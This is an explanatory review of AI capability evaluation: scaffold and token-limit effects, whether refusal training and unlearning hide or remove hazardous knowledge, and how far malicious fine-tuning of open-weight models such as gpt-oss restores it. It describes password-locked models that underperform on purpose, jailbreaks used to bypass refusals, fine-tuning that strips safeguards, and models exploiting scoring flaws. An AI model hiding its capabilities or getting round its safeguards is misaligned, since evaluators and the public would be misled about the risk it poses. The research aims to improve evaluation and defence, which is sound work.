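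The instructions determine how the model organises its work. In the standard loop, called ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. Other scaffolds make it plan first or divide the task among several copies of the model. Dividing a task can lose information, as when Gringras's map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options.

Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Simple scaffolds delete the oldest messages, which may include something the model still needs. Others use compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary.

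Most tests also limit the number of tokens, steps or hours. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model was about to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then:

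chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that the model solves 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But this calculation doesn't work with a test's average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example with GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its average was near 50%, so the calculation predicts that six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks, but the true figure could not be much above two thirds.

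Some failures come from faults in the test itself. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs among the things a simple pass rate can hide, so evaluators need to read the records of failed runs.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The study preregistered its hypotheses and gave every model three attempts at each question in each scaffold.

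The first scaffold is ReAct. In the second, planner–actor–rater, the model plans, uses the tools, and then judges the answer and can ask for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, counting only completed runs. The figures in brackets count runs that ended in an error as wrong.

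| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% (31.4%) | 52.9% (42.6%) | 25.4% (22.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% (52.3%) | 75.5% (62.0%) | 72.6% (59.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% (55.8%) | 84.9% (69.8%) | 82.4% (65.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The gap was largest for Opus, at 28 points by Starace's calculation, which leaves out runs affected by one software fault. Anthropic's web tool had begun to return an error code that Anthropic's programming library did not recognise, which caused 43 of the 46 failed Opus runs in the planner–actor–rater scaffold. If all 46 runs would otherwise have given wrong answers, the scaffold's advantage over ReAct is about 14 points. If all would have given right answers, it is about 32. The scaffold therefore improved Opus's results, but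 by an uncertain amount.

Whether the ranking held depends on how the same failures are counted. Among completed runs, GPT-5.5 did best with ReAct, Opus with planner–actor–rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. If failed runs count as wrong, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku come third, fourth and fifth with every scaffold, and only the top two models change places. The failures tended to occur after the software had removed earlier steps from a long run. Long runs probably involved harder questions, so the figures for completed runs may overstate the Claude models' performance.

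The two planning scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor, whereas ReAct had an interactive web browser. Comparing the two planning scaffolds therefore gives a cleaner measure of the scaffold's effect. Among completed runs, switching from planner–actor–rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 27.5 points and Opus's by 2.5, but raised Gemini's by 10.8. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter a great deal even when the tools stay the same, and a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another.

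It was also hard to predict which scaffold would do best. Starace expected planner-then-executor to have an extra advantage on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that support disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. More tool calls didn't mean better answers either. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine and six for the other two, but it recovered less often after a tool error.

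Starace turned reasoning off for every model to control costs. A model that reasons before acting might plan without a scaffold prompting it to, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Weak and strong elicitation

The gap for Opus is similar to an earlier one that Starace cites. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, using a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%.

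The agent loop accounts for only part of that 29-point difference. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the strongest scaffolds usually also allow more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating a bug and for writing tests. An attacker could also tailor a scaffold to a task, but a sufficiently detailed one would start to supply part of the skill being tested.

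*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports similar variation on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where the same model's scores differed by a median of 15.6 points between scaffolds. When teams resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. These comparisons aren't controlled, because some teams put in more effort and tune their scaffold to a particular model.

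Scores on small tests can vary a lot by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks involving a simulated retail customer. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. But repeating one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings moved its score from 73% to 87%. The paper also mentions a report that one of the benchmark's official scaffolds included solved examples that overlapped with the test questions, which could inflate scores.

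Studies disagree about how much changing the scaffold affects model rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Its reliability score was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, though the second estimate was very uncertain. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, finds that a new scaffold changes the scores but roughly preserves the order, and argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. The GAIA results partly fit this, since Haiku always came last. A stable order isn't enough for a dangerous capability evaluation, because if every model scores 20 points too low, the ranking is correct but a dangerous model may still fall below the alert threshold.

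### Published evaluations lag behind the frontier

The model in a published evaluation may also be out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the median gap between the tested models and the best public model at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

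The size of this gap depends on the date of testing, which Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful in other ways, so this median may not hold for the rest of the literature.

Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" index mainly measures the choice of model and can't show how much a better scaffold would have raised any paper's score. Their evidence on elicitation comes from what papers disclose. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or its settings.

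### Raising the limits on cybersecurity tests

UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, each reran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with much higher token limits. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so a well-funded attacker could afford many.

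These reruns changed mainly the limit, so they are easier to interpret than a comparison between two teams with different scaffolds. But they don't show what a specialised hacking scaffold would add. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 strong elicitation would score 11 points higher than weak elicitation on Cybench, compared with 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that the gap was smaller on Cybench because far less effort had gone into improving scores on it. A small elicitation gap may therefore mean only that few people have tried to improve scores on the benchmark.

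Token limits have the greatest effect on the longest tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the tokens that agents need with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is approximately:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 60% to 100% more tokens. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

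The token limit also changes a model's time horizon, which is the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased UK AISI's estimate for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it is probably longer than any task in the suite, where the longest was 12 hours when UK AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). UK AISI had also warned there that horizons become impossible to calculate without the lower limit, because the models succeed so often.

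The benefit is uneven across other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five non-cyber tests in the same scaffold. They raised the token limits and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The two gains in the table overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Test | Usual limit → raised limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
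|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million tokens | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

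The usual limits on the two software tests were already high, which helps explain the small gains there. HealthBench's limit was low, but raising it more than 600-fold still barely helped. UK AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

The gains from repeated submissions depend on a generous scoring rule that gives full credit if any submission is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks, because an agent can often see whether an attempt worked, but less realistic for questions about laboratory work, where checking an answer may require an experiment.

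### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding the faulty runs, this was true of the Claude models on GAIA's easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest model, was slightly more sensitive to the scaffold than the others.

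A model that solves nearly every question in any scaffold has little to gain from a better one. Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview solved UK AISI's six longest cybersecurity tasks on every attempt under the 2.5-million-token limit, so a higher limit could not have improved its score on them. Such results show that the test has become too easy, and the scaffold could still matter on harder tasks. But this can't explain every small gap between scaffolds, because GPT-5.5's gap was just 6 points on GAIA's harder questions, where it scored only 76% to 82%.

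In its January update, METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 models with more tasks and different testing software, and the new estimates mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Because the tasks and software changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software, but it makes a large systematic error from the old setup less likely.

Token limits seem increasingly important on hard tasks. UK AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the estimated growth in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same limit for every generation could therefore underestimate both its newest model and the rate of progress.

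### What still limits agent measurements

Before each main test, METR looks for a suitable scaffold by trying out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. It fixes spurious failures and then uses a separate set of tasks for the measurement. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether the model gained points by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

The tasks have become the next constraint. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at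 coding.

Performance is harder to measure on tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody knows how much a better scaffold would help with such tasks. To find out, human experts would have to judge the work from each scaffold, which is slower and more expensive than an automatic check.

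## Does safety training remove a dangerous capability or hide it?

Training a model to refuse mostly hides a dangerous capability. The effects of unlearning vary more. Some methods do little more than teach the model to refuse, while others disrupt the model so badly that it can no longer give a readable answer. Long fine-tuning can erase a capability, but the evidence comes from small models. Much of the research also uses counting, stories and maths in place of hazardous knowledge, so applying its findings to virology is an inference.

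### Three possibilities

Suppose a safety-trained model gets a low score on virology questions and the software has read its answers correctly. The capability may be intact, with the model declining to use it. It may be suppressed, so that prompts don't bring it out but a little training does. Or it may be gone, so that the model would have to learn it again. Each possibility predicts a different kind of recovery:

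| Capability | How quickly performance returns | How widely it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | At once, with another prompt or scoring rule | Across the whole subject |
| Suppressed | After a few examples or training steps | Even on topics the training left out |
| Gone | As slowly as in a model that never had it | Mainly on what the training covered |

To tell a suppressed capability from a lost one by how quickly it returns under fine-tuning, evaluators need to compare the model with one that never had the capability and gets the same training. They also need to check how widely performance returns. A higher virology score after fine-tuning on virology may reflect new learning, which is a much less likely explanation if the model was trained on something unrelated.

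There is strong evidence that ordinary refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact. Models that refuse an open question can still answer it correctly in a forced-choice format, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy barely changed when they removed the safeguards.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning hides capabilities because it usually leaves the original capability in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

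Jain and colleagues took a small model that had learned mainly to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings always had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. It stopped reporting the number of *a*s, but a simple classifier (a "probe") could still read that number from the model's internal activity. Switching off 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old behaviour.

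They also tested small models that write children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists, were fine-tuned to stop, and then were trained on twists again. A control model saw no stories with twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
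| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three started at 12%, and the first two recovered faster, which suggests that they had kept something useful. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a test run only at that point would have missed the difference. With the other two suppression methods, 31% to 69% of stories still had twists before retraining, so those models had less to recover.

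The account applies best to fine-tuning that changes the model in small steps. Jain and colleagues used learning rates, which set the size of each step, 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher rate, the probes sometimes did worse, which suggests that training had begun to change the capability itself.

### What later work made of it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, cites Jain and colleagues among recent work suggesting that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to a model, and infers that undoing refusal training may take little effort. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the evidence covers only selected models and doesn't show that training leaves the core reasoning circuits unchanged.

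Fine-tuning can hide refusals in the same way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples made two families of models comply with harmful requests, and that 10 safety examples were enough to restore their refusals. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Hidden capabilities may not last forever, though. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but could still interpret them for far longer. If η is the learning rate, the two times scale as:

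steps until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

steps until the internal representation decays ∝ 1/η²

The behaviour stops because the training data push the weights consistently in one direction, so the change after *t* steps at learning rate η is proportional to η × t. The representation decays because random variation between batches makes the weights drift. These random steps partly cancel, so the change is proportional to η × √t. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the behaviour takes ten times as many steps to stop, but the representation takes a hundred times as many to decay. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the capability is hidden but still there.

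Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. When they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately, but once the representations had begun to decay, it relearned French much less well. They saw the pattern only in some cases in larger models that write code. They studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example text, and reinforcement learning may work differently.

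A model may still have an ability that prompts fail to recover. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 579 maths solutions, repeating each about eight times. The model solved 95.4% of test problems, but only 59.3% after 20 further training steps on everyday instructions. Prompting it to continue whenever it stopped early recovered 41% of the loss, measured against a model that had seen each of its solutions only once. A criterion fixed in advance classed this result as a loss of the skill.

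Training suggested the opposite. Five steps on new maths problems, using 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap. Twenty steps on responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no maths did the same, so the model probably wasn't relearning the maths. Recovery may have been easier than usual because Sheikh trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged.

### Password-locked models

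When retraining raises a score, it can be hard to tell whether it revealed an old ability or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They fine-tuned a strong model on two kinds of example:

prompt → a weak model's answer

password + prompt + password → a strong model's answer

The resulting model performs like the weak one unless the password is present. Its score with the password measures what it can still do, so an elicitation method should recover that much without the password.

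Greenblatt and colleagues used five tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, explaining a bug in code, and applying simple functions in sequence (a toy task). For the first four, they password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to prompts that didn't include the password.

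On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU, which is multiple choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a handful of multiple-choice questions and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

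Training in one area also restored performance in others. For example, training on one area of maths unlocked the rest, and training on either code or maths helped with the other, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the benefit varied more between subjects.

On the code critique task, fine-tuning on reference critiques left the model well below its score with the password, regardless of how many critiques were used. But when Greenblatt and colleagues used critiques from the strong model they had used to build the lock, performance came very close to the password level. The ability was still there, and the reference critiques were probably too hard for the model to imitate. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, also often left performance far below the password level.

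Reinforcement learning was less reliable. Greenblatt and colleagues used it for cases where an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the performance on code and critiques. It worked less well on maths, because the locked model imitated a weak model that solved very few problems, which left few correct answers to reinforce. It recovered no performance in a model locked to produce random text.

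Natural cases may be harder to unlock than planted ones. A planted lock can be one simple rule, whereas the conditions that hide a real capability may be much more complicated. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour directly, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Their locked models at least attempted the tasks, so reinforcement learning had something to reward, while a model with a naturally hidden capability might never produce a useful answer.

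The lock also came from fine-tuning, which may make only shallow changes. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on the toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much. The results for password-locked models therefore show that a few examples can be enough, but we can't infer from them how many a safety-trained commercial model would need.

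### Unlearning

Unlearning is harder to classify, because it can damage both a model's knowledge and its ability to answer. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern. Another method, ELM, trains the model to respond to hazardous questions as it would if told it was a novice.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested both on Zephyr-7B, using reworded and reformatted versions of WMDP's biology questions. They counted a reply as correctly formatted only if its next token was A, B, C or D, and scored all other replies at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The original model scored 66.5% on the biology questions.

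| Method | Replies in the right format | Accuracy of those replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 40% | about 40% | about 30% |
| ELM | 90% | about 30% | about 30% |

The two models have the same overall score for different reasons. ELM's usually gave a letter, and it was usually wrong. RMU's mostly failed to give a letter at all, so its score depends heavily on the rule for unreadable replies:

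0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

If those replies had counted as wrong, RMU's score would have been 16%, well below chance. A model that has lost some knowledge can still guess, so a score that far below chance suggests that the model's output is broken. The score doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge.

For RMU, the other checks found little sign that the capability remained. Scoring the likelihood of each answer letter gave results similar to the written answers, and probes found no meaningful information about the correct answer. The 40% accuracy is also below the 46% from always choosing the longest option on the original questions, and the model may have replied properly mostly to easier questions, which would raise its score.

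ELM, by contrast, left the model's output well-formed, but Jang and colleagues raised its accuracy to 57.3% by adding irrelevant text to the prompt. The probes could then recover the answers too. Nothing in the prompt taught any biology, so most of the knowledge must have been intact. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that 38% of Llama-3-8B's written answers still implied the correct one after ELM, the highest share for any of their 12 unlearning methods.

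A reply of "I don't know" isn't good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge either. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that IDK+AP, which trains models to give this reply, produced it often but left multiple-choice accuracy high, a result they call masked knowledge. They also added "I don't know" as an option in the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with another family of methods chose it often, but the rate fell towards chance when Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, which showed that the models had been responding to the option's position rather than its meaning.

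Retraining can help show whether knowledge was lost or only suppressed. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the hazardous text or on unrelated tasks such as maths and sentiment classification. Both restored some performance, and the hazardous text restored more. The recovery from unrelated tasks is more informative about suppression, because training on maths problems would not teach a model virology. Some of that recovery could still come from better guessing or more readable output.

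Compressing a model is another check, since rounding its weights adds no information. Fan and colleagues tried this with NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers. Storing each weight in four bits raised the score on a separate test of knowledge of certain books from 2% to 30%, so much of the apparently missing knowledge was still there. On WMDP, the score stayed at 28% after the same compression. The book result shows that unlearning can hide knowledge, but not whether it hid or removed the biology knowledge.

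### The safety tax

Safety training can also reduce abilities that developers want to keep. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful requests with direct refusals, and the other included long written reasoning.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
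| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The direct refusals left the model worse at these tests than it had been before any reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as this kind of drop:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

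The definition covers any fall in performance, whether the ability is gone or only suppressed. Suppression is plausible here. Every direct refusal came with the same short piece of reasoning, so the model may have learned to end its reasoning early.

Huang and colleagues suggested that the trade-off was unavoidable, but the size of the tax depends heavily on the training method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same direct-refusal dataset on three other reasoning models. They froze each original weight matrix W and trained only a small correction:

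new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here B and A are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can change. With a rank of 1, the models became about as safe as they did with full fine-tuning, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. Training on refusal data therefore doesn't have to damage reasoning. Full fine-tuning changed the weights in many more directions than refusal seems to need.

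*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on its own output. In the first, the model imitates a fixed set of safe answers that it wrote earlier. In the second, it writes new answers during training, and a frozen copy of the model with safety instructions corrects them token by token. The table shows average accuracy on two maths tests and one science test, calculated from the paper's results.

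| Model | Before safety training | Fixed answers | New answers with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.5% | 68.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.8% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 74.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

Correcting new answers reduced the tax for every model but didn't eliminate it. Fu and colleagues also include two coding tests in their overall average. On that average, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B finished slightly above their starting scores because large gains in coding outweighed small losses in maths and science.

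A direct test of whether the safety tax is reversible would briefly retrain an affected model on reasoning and compare it with a control. The closest evidence comes from Sheikh, who also trained the repeated-solutions model on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. Its maths accuracy fell to 22.5% and its typical response to about 100 tokens, but 20 steps of training on the format of reasoning recovered 97% of the loss. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports recovering damaged abilities without retraining, by removing the part of a fine-tuning update that looks like random noise. Neither study examined the safety tax, but they make it likely that much of the lost reasoning could be recovered.

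### Which training fits which possibility

Ordinary refusal training fits the "intact" row of the first table, at least for knowledge. Unlearning methods that teach a model to say "I don't know" or to answer like a novice mostly fit that row too, because a different prompt or question format can recover much of the hidden knowledge. The safety tax looks more like suppression, though some of it may be real loss.

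It is harder to tell whether RMU and NPO remove the capability or hide it. Prompts alone recovered little after RMU, and NPO damaged the model's writing in general. The partial recovery after unrelated training suggests that at least some unlearned models still have part of the knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The best comparison for measuring how much remains is a model that never learned the material, such as one whose developer filtered it out of the pretraining data.

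There is no strong evidence that any of these safety methods removes a capability completely. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could get closer to complete removal by continuing to train long after the unwanted behaviour stops. But the drift that erodes a hidden capability is random, so it could erode useful abilities as well.

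## How much could a malicious fine-tuner recover or add?

A malicious fine-tuner can recover most of the capability that refusals hide, often cheaply, but adding new capability is harder. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, the model's biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web, while its hacking scores barely changed. Models trained without hazardous text resist fine-tuning attacks much better. However, the best evidence for this comes from fairly small models, and they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

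### Recovering a capability and adding one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes undoing a model's safety training from optimising the model for harmful tasks. Anyone who holds the weights can attempt either, and a test of the released model alone measures neither. To separate them, an evaluator needs three versions of the model: the released one, a helpful-only one, and a specialised one that no longer refuses and has had extra training in the dangerous subject. Then:

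specialised score − released score = (helpful-only score − released score) + (specialised score − helpful-only score)

The gap between the helpful-only and released scores is the capability that the attacker recovers. The gap between the specialised and helpful-only scores is what the attacker adds, though some of it may come from better tool use or practice with the type of question rather than new knowledge. If a model's score rose from 0% to 30% and 28 of those points came from removing its refusals, the specialised training would have added only 2 points.

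There is plenty of evidence of recovery. Removing the safeguards from Llama-3 models greatly raised compliance but hardly changed their WMDP accuracy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Researchers who build safeguards to survive fine-tuning usually test them against an attack of fixed length, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models and continued the attack for three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. With Llama-3.1 and the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful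 as the undefended one. A short attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as a low token limit can in tests of a hacking agent.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers had often estimated the risk of an open-weight model from the released version's refusal rate on unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* criticises this practice because a determined attacker would modify the model first. OpenAI's researchers therefore modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b themselves, and OpenAI considered the results when it decided to release the model in August 2025.

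The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, so they were probably more skilled than most real attackers, though they did not necessarily have better data on weapons or hacking.

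They first made a helpful-only version, which refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, by contrast, fine-tuning away refusals noticeably lowered the quality of the models' answers. Testing with a crude attack can therefore understate how useful a model would be to a skilled attacker.

The researchers then made one version specialised in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged gpt-oss far from a dangerous level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

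### Biology

The largest change came on the Gryphon free-response test, whose written questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat, from initial idea to release. A second model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused, and the biology version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The biology version did no better than three rival open models once OpenAI allowed for random variation. The rivals refused some questions, so the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and repeated sampling to get around the refusals. The table compares the biology version with o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, and with the rival open models on all four of OpenAI's main biology tests.

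| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon free response | about 20% | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab protocols) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

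OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. The released gpt-oss refused often only on the Gryphon test, so removing refusals can't explain much of any gain on the other three tests. Browsing doesn't add knowledge to the weights, and the released model could already use a browser, so an attacker could give it one without fine-tuning.

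The training did not bring the model up to expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though it included data specifically for that skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't raise scores further. In four outside tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned versions averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

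### Hacking

The cybersecurity version gained very little. Researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges from high-school, college and uncategorised competitions, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error. They also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, that required chaining several steps together. Every model scored 0% on the networks without hints. On every test, o3 matched or beat all versions of gpt-oss.

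The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so the attacker had nothing to recover. Browsing didn't help much. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced information that advanced the task only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked websites with solutions to the challenges so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

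Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. Training on more hacking challenges may do little to fix these, especially in a model that has already had extensive training as an agent.

The researchers also tried other ways to raise the score, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps. None of them added more than four points. Making many more attempts might help more. OpenAI's researchers estimate, by extrapolating from their results, that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker searching a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but on a live network hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

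### What the comparison with o3 supports

OpenAI's safety framework sets a "High" capability threshold for each risk. In biology, a model reaches it if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that is no more capable than o3 should also be below High.

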